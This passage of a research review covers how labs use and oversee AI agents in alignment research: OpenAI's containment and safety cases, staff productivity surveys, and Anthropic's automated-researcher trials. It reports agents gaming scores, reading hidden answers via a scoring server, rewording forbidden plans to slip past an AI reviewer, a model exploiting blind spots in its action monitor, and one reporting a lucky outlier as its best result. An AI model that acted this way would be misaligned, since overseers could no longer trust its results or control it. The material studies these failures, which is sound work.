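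The two times are not quite comparable, because the 35 seconds start at the order to stop the model and exclude the time needed to notice the problem. An alert may still take up to 30 minutes after a concern comes up, so noticing a problem could now take far longer than stopping the model. OpenAI reduces this delay for the most obvious failure by automatically stopping a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A subtler failure, such as an agent altering its own test results, would still go unaddressed until somebody or something noticed it.

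OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The most advanced training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. This testing supports the view that better models can take over some of the checking, at least for a clearly defined task such as finding a way out of a sandbox.

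OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is low enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

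A safety case is an overall safety assessment, so it depends on the kind of judgement that is hardest to supervise. Requiring one would make sound alignment research more valuable to the lab, since missing evidence could delay a training run. It would also give staff a reason to accept weak evidence to avoid the delay. A lab could counter this by having people who are not responsible for the training schedule review the case.

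OpenAI describes a separate case in which a more capable model made an existing check inadequate. The model worked for long periods and could learn the blind spots of the system that approved its actions. Each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused its own use of the model, rebuilt the safeguards to monitor the whole sequence, and turned past incidents into tests for later models. The old procedure failed because the model had become better at long tasks, which is evidence that better models can create a need for new procedures.

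Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This may be true, but a company that does not want to stop training would have reason to say so anyway. OpenAI's descriptions are more informative because they include failures and costs. But they come from the company whose safeguards failed, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI built than of how well it works.

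### New priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic has also described a change within alignment research itself. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had aimed to explain networks fully. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would turn to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

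The team had to choose between a fuller understanding later and partial tools now, which no benchmark could have settled. The pace of AI progress affects how long the team can wait. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, models will improve as much in 18 months as they used to in three years. Faster progress in capabilities can therefore change which safety questions are worth asking, even if agents don't speed up the safety research.

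Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In the deception project, such a tool might give researchers evidence of what a model believed when it made a false statement. To test the translation, however, they would need examples in which they already knew what the model believed, and these are hard to find for the reasons Smith and colleagues gave. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

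## Surveys and interviews on productivity, skills and supervision

Surveys and interviews are the main evidence on which work researchers hand to AI and whether they can still check it, since counts of merged code show neither. Staff are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them, but their accounts of how they divide work with AI are more useful.

### Use and delegation at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done. They estimated that a year earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%.

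These averages are less exact than they look, because Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands such as 40–60% more work done. It also began by asking for the respondent's name, which gave people a reason to overrate their employer's product. Enthusiasts may be overrepresented too, because about half the respondents had volunteered by answering a post on internal chat channels. The rest were the 31% who replied when Anthropic messaged 207 employees directly.

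Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including documentation, tests, small tools and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. If shares of work are shares of output, these tasks made up about 16% of all output (0.27 × 0.59). A 50% gain means that a third of current output is extra, so roughly half of the extra output was work that nobody would have done without Claude. People would have got to the other half eventually. The work that nobody would have done may include some valuable experiments, but staff did none of it when they had to do it by hand.

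People typically spent slightly less time on each type of task and produced much more. Some took far longer on tasks with Claude than without it, usually because they had to clean up its code or understand something they had not written.

More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They mostly delegated tasks they could check easily. One called Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also delegated boring or self-contained tasks, and kept high-level design and decisions that needed taste for themselves.

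This boundary moved quickly between February and August 2025. The share of Claude Code use that went to designing or planning code rose from 1% to 9.9%, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Anthropic measured these changes from transcripts rather than people's memories, although another AI tool classified the tasks.

An interviewee said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude" because its quality is not critical. This habit makes sense if the only worry is maintaining the code, but it would suit alignment research badly, because there the code produces the evidence. A hidden mistake like the answer-length limit in Epoch AI's pilot can lead to a false conclusion even if the team deletes the code the next day.

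Anthropic published very little about its alignment staff. Its Alignment & Safety team used Claude Code for front-end development more than any other team, often to visualize data, but this was only 7.5% of the team's use. This fits a wider pattern of people using Claude for work outside their expertise. Anthropic did not report the team's survey answers separately, so it is unclear whether alignment researchers delegate less than other staff or find Claude's work harder to check.

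### Why self-reported gains differ so much

By 2026, technical workers were reporting much larger gains:

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | 1.5 times (mean) |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | 3 times (median) |
| METR, same survey | 349 technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians of three questions) |
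| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output on projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4 times (median) |

Better models explain part of the rise. When METR asked the same question about value for different dates, the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. But the answers also depend on the wording. METR asked people how long they would have taken to produce the same value without AI, and separately what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer "half" to the second question, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

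METR's sample also makes the figures hard to generalize. The response rate was only about 2% among the people it emailed, but far higher among its own staff and their contacts. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

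METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier trial, in which developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. It also suggests that they may have different tasks, or fewer chances to switch to work where AI helps most. METR's research on what AI systems can do resembles the work of a lab's safety team more than most programming does, so if the type of work explains the low estimates, a safety team should expect smaller gains than the rest of its lab.

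The largest estimate comes from the poll Anthropic ran in March 2026, when staff had internal access to Mythos Preview. Respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only projects they would have worked on regardless. This restriction should have excluded most of the optional dashboards and side projects. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

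Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that the figure was very unlikely to be literally true. A researcher uplift of 4 would have to cover thinking and meetings as well as coding. By his formula, that uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster, close to Anthropic's twofold threshold. He thought well-informed employees would put the uplift closer to his own guess of 1.55 than to 4.

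People who truthfully report a fourfold gain may mean something weaker, such as working four times faster on tasks they chose because they had AI, or getting help equivalent to having four times as many colleagues.

Anthropic's own interpretation of the poll also suggests that the company did not intend a literal reading of the uplift of 4 that staff reported. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how labour speeds up research, or the 4 measures something other than researcher uplift.

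The system card reports that staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in the first weeks of internal use. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

Greenblatt's guess is not firm evidence either. It is well below Kwa's figure of 2.5 for the same spring and the 3.7 implied by METR's assessment in October, when staff had better models. The poll's estimate was probably too high for March, but a literal fourfold gain no longer seems implausible.

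METR recommends that labs define value carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers about it, instead of asking each employee about their own work. Greenblatt would like a third party to ask the questions. Either approach would be better than a chat poll. For safety work, the managers would also need to know which results were sound, which is harder than knowing which features shipped.

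### Do people lose the skills they need to supervise AI?

The interviews at Anthropic also revealed a problem that productivity figures don't measure. People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude do the coding. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of mistake only someone with experience would recognize.

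Several people said they were learning less about their systems. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code unrelated to the fault and gradually learns how the system works. With Claude, they go straight to the fault and skip that reading. One engineer worried less about being unable to do the work than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". Some staff now solve occasional problems without Claude to stay in practice.

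Others were unconcerned because they thought they could recover the skills if necessary, or would never need them again, just as most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand. The comparison works only for tasks that AI does reliably. Programmers can ignore memory because their programming languages manage it automatically, whereas most of Anthropic's staff still felt they had to check most of Claude's work.

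Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a related worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, that people who use AI do not learn the skills in the first place. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

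The programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by working out what had gone wrong.

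The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
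| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the last three groups averaged about 69%, as good as the programmers without AI, and the first three averaged about 33%. But only access to AI was random. Programmers chose how to use it, and the ones who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. For that reason, and because the groups are tiny, the averages don't show that AI does no harm if people ask it to explain.

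InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result is not specific to beginners. That makes it more relevant to alignment researchers, who have to learn new tools throughout their careers.

But the trial measured only one hour of learning. It did not test whether experts forget what they already know, as many of Anthropic's staff feared, and the evidence for that is still their own impressions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make the problem worse because people can delegate to them with even less thought, which is plausible but untested. There is also no comparable trial for fuzzier skills, such as judging whether a test really measures deception.

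The pilot studies for the trial also showed how hard it can be to make people practise without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance.

### Team practices associated with gains from AI

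The interviews and the trial concern individuals, whereas Google's DORA group studies how organizations develop software. For *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They concluded that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, making well-run organizations better and struggling ones worse.

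Google's DORA report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, attributes the greatest returns from AI to good internal platforms, clear workflows and teams that agree on what they are doing. Without these, local gains often disappear at later stages of development. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub, where gains shrank between writing code and releasing it. The DORA report also recommends seven practices, including a clear AI policy, a healthy data ecosystem and a focus on users.

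DORA calls these practices "proven" to amplify the benefits of AI, which is too strong for a survey that ran for five weeks. People in a well-run company may rate both its workflows and its AI tools favourably even if neither improved the other. Google, which runs DORA, also sells AI tools and platforms. The result agrees with older studies of computers and workplace organization, but like the survey by Bresnahan and colleagues, it covers only one point in time.

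More than 80% of survey respondents believed that AI had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote, so some found AI productive without trusting it. The survey figures do not show whether this distrust leads anyone to check the code, which is the important question for a safety team.

### Skills for working with agents

Staff need to be able to specify a task well enough for an agent to do it. One of Anthropic's interviewees called the "cold start problem" the biggest obstacle, because Claude lacks much of what a team knows about its own code. Explaining that context can take longer than doing the task. In the deception project, for example, a researcher might have to warn an agent not to use file names that reveal the test. The evidence that this skill matters comes from interviews, and nobody has measured how much results improve when specifications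 are better.

There is stronger evidence that people need to be able to spot wrong results. When Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, they listed verification and taste among its main weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher. The system card describes a task in which the model, while optimizing a program's speed, ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as its new best. The measurement was real, so a reviewer who only checked that the program had run and produced that number would have approved it. To catch the problem, the reviewer would also have needed to ask how many attempts the model had made.

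Asking the agent to check its own work is not always enough. In another example, a user twice asked Mythos Preview to check the facts in a tutorial and still found errors. In a third, the model gave two confident but contradictory answers about how a piece of software behaved. The user asked it to run a test, which took one attempt and showed that the second answer was wrong. Part of the skill is knowing which quick test would settle a question. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate the model's limits, so they do not show how often such mistakes occur.

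Directing many agents at once is the least studied of these skills. Some of Anthropic's staff already ran several copies of Claude at once in 2025, and one estimated that at least 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code. Another expected to be accountable for the work of up to 100 copies. The transcripts show that people intervened less over time, with human turns per session falling from 6.2 in February to 4.1 in August. They do not show how many agents one person can supervise before mistakes start to get through, which a lab would need to know to decide how many agents each researcher should run.

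Training juniors is the hardest of the four to arrange. Anthropic describes a typical career in which new employees start with tasks that others specify, then work towards broader goals, and eventually decide which problems deserve attention. Agents now do much of the first stage. If a lab stops giving that work to juniors, it will have to find another way to teach them to recognize a failed experiment.

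Juniors also had less contact with senior colleagues. One person at Anthropic sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, although about half the staff reported no change in how they collaborated. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from juniors, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The Trio trial might suggest otherwise, but both could be right. A junior may learn quickly by asking Claude to explain an unfamiliar system, but learn nothing by asking only for the finished code.

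Based on the trial, labs could have juniors explain generated code before they submit it and debug some problems alone. Both practices would slow them down at first. To test whether they are worth the time, a lab could train one group of new researchers with them and another without them for six months, then compare how many planted errors each group finds in agents' results.

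## Experiments with AI agents that do alignment research

In two trials in 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave groups of AI agents an alignment problem with a numerical score and let them look for solutions. The agents did well, but people first had to build an environment for them to work in and design a score worth improving.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes an April 2026 trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. It stands in for a problem labs expect to face later, when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

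In the main task, a small model guessed which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents had to train a model eight times larger on these unreliable guesses, so that the student became better than its teacher. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

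Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. In the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

This comparison slightly favors the agents. The researchers only adjusted existing methods, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their final score partly reflects taking the best of many attempts at the same test.

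Results on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The code result was about twice what the human researchers' methods achieved. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect their way of drawing out what the model knew was too crude. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 78% of the gap. Neither account describes a production-scale test of the method that recovered 97%.

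### What people built for the April trial

Before the agents began their five-day run, Wen and colleagues built three datasets with known answers and put substantial effort into making them hard to game. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the answer from the difficulty alone. They removed the answers from the agents' sandboxes and set up a separate server to score predictions. They also supplied training code, working versions of the published methods, a forum and a shared store for code, and kept the logs where agents could not delete them by accident. Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a person played in this trial, which describes the five days when the agents were running but leaves out this preparation.

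The researchers then kept the model the same and changed how the agents worked, which none of the studies of programmers did. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for looking inside the model or reweighting the data, made a large difference. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers did.

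More detailed instructions made the agents less effective in development runs, though the researchers did not confirm this at full scale. When Claude wrote a list of specific ideas in advance, many sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents wasted time on them. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it pushed agents straight from a plan into a full experiment when a quick test could have shown that the idea was wrong.

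How the agents shared results also mattered. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out, they exchanged no direct messages, so they depended on the forum. Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying every finding into each agent's sandbox, which let agents come across results they would not have known to search for.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One agent working on mathematics noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Agents working on code ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others used the scoring server to pick out lucky runs or to work out some of the hidden answers. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed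 about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. They also report spending far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than it would have taken to invent them. This supports Leike's assumption that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, at least when the candidates have already been selected by score.

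### The harness in the August trial

Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a harness that gave agents fewer chances to game the score. The deception project was one of ten they ran with this setup, each on a different kind of misbehaviour.

A run begins with a literature survey. Four agents search the web in parallel, each covering a different area, such as general safety training methods or the causes of the particular failure. For each published method, they write a short recipe that another agent could follow. The research agents can consult the survey and add to it throughout the run.

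Five research agents then work in parallel. Each receives a briefing with a definition of the failure, the benchmarks that count towards the score, the model's current result on each benchmark, and the rules. The briefing contains no test questions and does not identify the held-out benchmark. Each agent reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few ideas and chooses one.

Before training anything, the agent writes a short paper on its method. The paper must explain why the method should work, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective, data and settings. The harness freezes this text before there are any results.

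Two AI monitors then review the method. One reads the code to check that it uses no benchmark data, no training data written by the agent or another frontier model, and no larger model to generate data. The other compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. Approval covers only that exact code, so the agent has to apply again if it edits even one line.

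After the model has trained for half an hour, a separate evaluator scores it. The held-out data belongs to a different user account, so the research agents don't have permission to open it, and the evaluator sends back only overall figures. The harness posts the result and the code to the forum and ranks the method on a leaderboard. The agent starts its next attempt in a fresh session and relies on a memory file for what it has already tried. A run lasts until the scores stop improving, up to a limit of 48 hours, and typically covers about 150 methods.

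This process is more rigid than the one in April, when fixed workflows made agents perform worse. It may do less harm because it mostly controls when agents must stop for a check and lets them choose their methods. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a looser arrangement, so any harm from the extra control is unmeasured.

### Why a method must improve every benchmark

As in the deception project, a method's combined score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap, c₁ to cₙ, that it closes on the benchmarks:

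combined score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The best method for reducing sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's mistaken belief, shows the effect. It closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its combined score was only 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third. An ordinary average would have been about 36%, and an agent could have raised it further by working only on the easiest benchmark.

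Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents have just one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three larger runs tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team improved its own benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks it had not seen.

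The geometric mean becomes too strict when agents work on many failures at once. If a model already behaves well on one of ten measures, a method can hardly improve that measure, and a single zero would cancel all its other gains. For joint runs on ten failures, Chen and colleagues therefore used

score = (number of failures improved / 10) × (geometric mean over the improved failures)

Closing 20% of the gap on all ten failures gives a score of 20%, and so does closing 40% on five of them.

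### Results on ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of their report, give the results for each failure. The last column ignores whether the human idea damaged the model's general abilities:

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0% |
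| Deception | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 40% | No ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

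The size of the improvement varied widely. Petri's judge rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.7. If 1 is a perfect score, the method closed about 28% of the gap in these conversations, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closed 86% of the gap. Petri's scale and the benchmarks' are not equivalent, but a lab that looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the deception method was slightly better than the prompt injection one.

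The top-ranked methods may also have been little better than those in the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 with Petri, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, so they treat this as an open question. If the pattern holds, a lab would do better to stop a search early and spend the remaining time on a different kind of test.

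### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of them. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. On average, a team of agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

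The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could revise their methods after every score. Chen and colleagues implemented each of the researchers' ideas and trained it with three random seeds. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably somewhat too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable.

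Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents' average covers the best of many attempts from each of several runs, while the researchers' average covers six untested proposals, the best of which closed 68%.

Like the agents' best method, that proposal trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The researcher described its settings as starting values to tune, but never had the chance to tune them. On deception, at least, the agents' advantage may have come largely from being able to experiment.

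Agents can experiment cheaply. A full 48-hour run with five agents cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, while one idea from a human cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour. The agents' cost excludes the processors used for training, and neither cost includes preparing the benchmarks.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, starting agents from a researcher's idea did not help. The 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea reached similar scores to the 30 that did not. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of five agents a different researcher's idea, but after about 20 methods, the agents' methods were no more varied than those of agents that had all started from the same idea.

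This is consistent with the April trial, where different starting points helped a great deal when they were vague directions, but specific ideas did badly. The August agents also had a survey of published work, so even the runs without a human idea drew on years of human research. The August trial shows only that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to that survey.

### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

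The models in the main trial were small, with two to seven billion parameters. For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65% of the gap on ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a strong result for about 2,400 training examples, but the remaining gap was a quarter larger than the released model's (35% versus 28%).

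In this test, Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 tried to raise and the final comparison, so its results were not independent evidence, unlike in the main trial. Anthropic says the winning data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for everything users might ask, and the test covered only ten failures. The result does suggest that a lab could quickly fix a known problem in a large model if it already had a good test for that problem.

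### Removing parts of the harness

To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the run on sycophancy with some of them missing:

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| The full harness | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, and removing the survey lowered it by nearly nine. These are the most direct tests so far of whether an organizational complement makes agents more productive, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. The harness without internet even scored higher than the full one, which is hard to explain except by chance. A lab would need many more runs to decide whether a forum is worth having.

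Restricting the training methods had a larger effect. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, closed 4.5% of the gap, even when they could generate any data. Agents with no such restriction closed 26.4%. Also allowing a technique that keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy raised the 4.5% to 18.7%. These results also come from single runs, but the differences are much larger. A badly chosen restriction could therefore reduce agents' progress more than a missing tool would.

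### The work that people still did

People chose the ten failures and decided what would count as fixing them. They also looked for benchmarks, and read about 25 test items and 25 model answers for each candidate. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that bad answers reflected the failure itself rather than a misunderstanding of the test. With four to six benchmarks for each failure, they would have read 2,000 to 3,000 test items and answers in total, or fewer if they checked parts of the same benchmark together.

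Choosing the held-out benchmarks required knowledge of the subject. A model that lies under pressure and a model that follows an instruction to lie may need different fixes. The held-out benchmark for deception therefore had to test lying under pressure in new situations. An agent that confused these two kinds of lying could have rejected a good method.

People also set the capability check, which has 700 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. A method fails only if the uncertainty range for one of its scores lies entirely below the range for the untrained model. With so few questions, the check misses any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

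This weakness affected the results. All ten winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points, and all ten still passed the check. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if rises and drops were equally likely, ten independent drops in a row would happen only about once in a thousand trials, though these ten are not fully independent because some of them started from the same model. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The first version of the full report also said that they preserved capabilities, but the later version says "largely". Detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions.

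Chen and colleagues anticipated that agents might make a model look safer by having it refuse more requests, so they also rejected any method that increased needless refusals. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, 69 of the 73 rejections involved refusals. One rejected method scored 48%, while the best method that passed scored 21.6%. Without this rule, the agents would have presented a less helpful model as their best result.

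Agents could perhaps take over some of this work. To find out how well they build benchmarks, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent based on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 create tests for other research agents, with different amounts of human help. In one comparison, the tests concerned whether authors' replies to reviewers had resolved the reviewers' criticisms. A lower score means a harder benchmark:

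| Human help | Score of Muse Spark 1.1 | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent also chose the topic) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

The benchmark that the agent built without help was nearly useless for telling good models apart. Unaided versions also failed validity checks more often. In some drafts, the agent left the answers in the supporting files, used well-known bugs that the models had probably memorized, or cited a source it had never retrieved.

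Li and colleagues ran the condition without help only once, and Muse Spark judged the validity of its own benchmarks. They also gave detailed instructions and good sources together, so it is unclear which helped more. A benchmark can also be hard without being good. Still, the results suggest that a lab cannot yet hand over benchmark design with a one-line request, though Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve.

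### Cheating among the agents' methods

After each run, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the full record of the agents' actions and reasoning. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), counting failed attempts. That is about four in a typical run of 150 or more methods.

In 26 of the 39 cheating cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents made training data that imitated the tests, or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

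The true rate may be higher, because the monitors could count only the cheating they detected. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the agents used the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Li and colleagues also found, using a benchmark they built for the purpose, that current research agents are not good enough at locating cheating.

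Resubmitting a model for a luckier score is hard to distinguish from ordinary research, because an agent that makes a trivial change and tries again also gets another chance at a lucky result. With 150 attempts, some methods will rank too high even if no agent cheats. A lab would therefore need to run fresh tests on the winner, which deal with both deliberate resubmission and honest luck.

### Failures that are slow to appear or have no benchmark

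Both trials used problems that suit agents unusually well, because each attempt took at most a few hours and produced a numerical result. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days. If testing one method took two days, five agents would need 60 days to test 150. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

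Other failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new. Research on them is harder to check because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, agents' mistakes would be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. With such a tool, a lab could start a run much sooner after finding a problem, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples and recognize them as a failure.

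## Arguments about checking research that no benchmark can score

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because they judged this kind of alignment work comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues published an argument about the rest of alignment research, where no benchmark can show whether a result is right. They conclude that a lab could become confident that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent sabotages anything.

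### How an error reaches a safety assessment

The plan they examine works one generation at a time. People and current agents study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the lab puts the model to work, including on assessing its successor. The estimate must also be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the models that a lab considers 1% likely to be scheming are in fact scheming.

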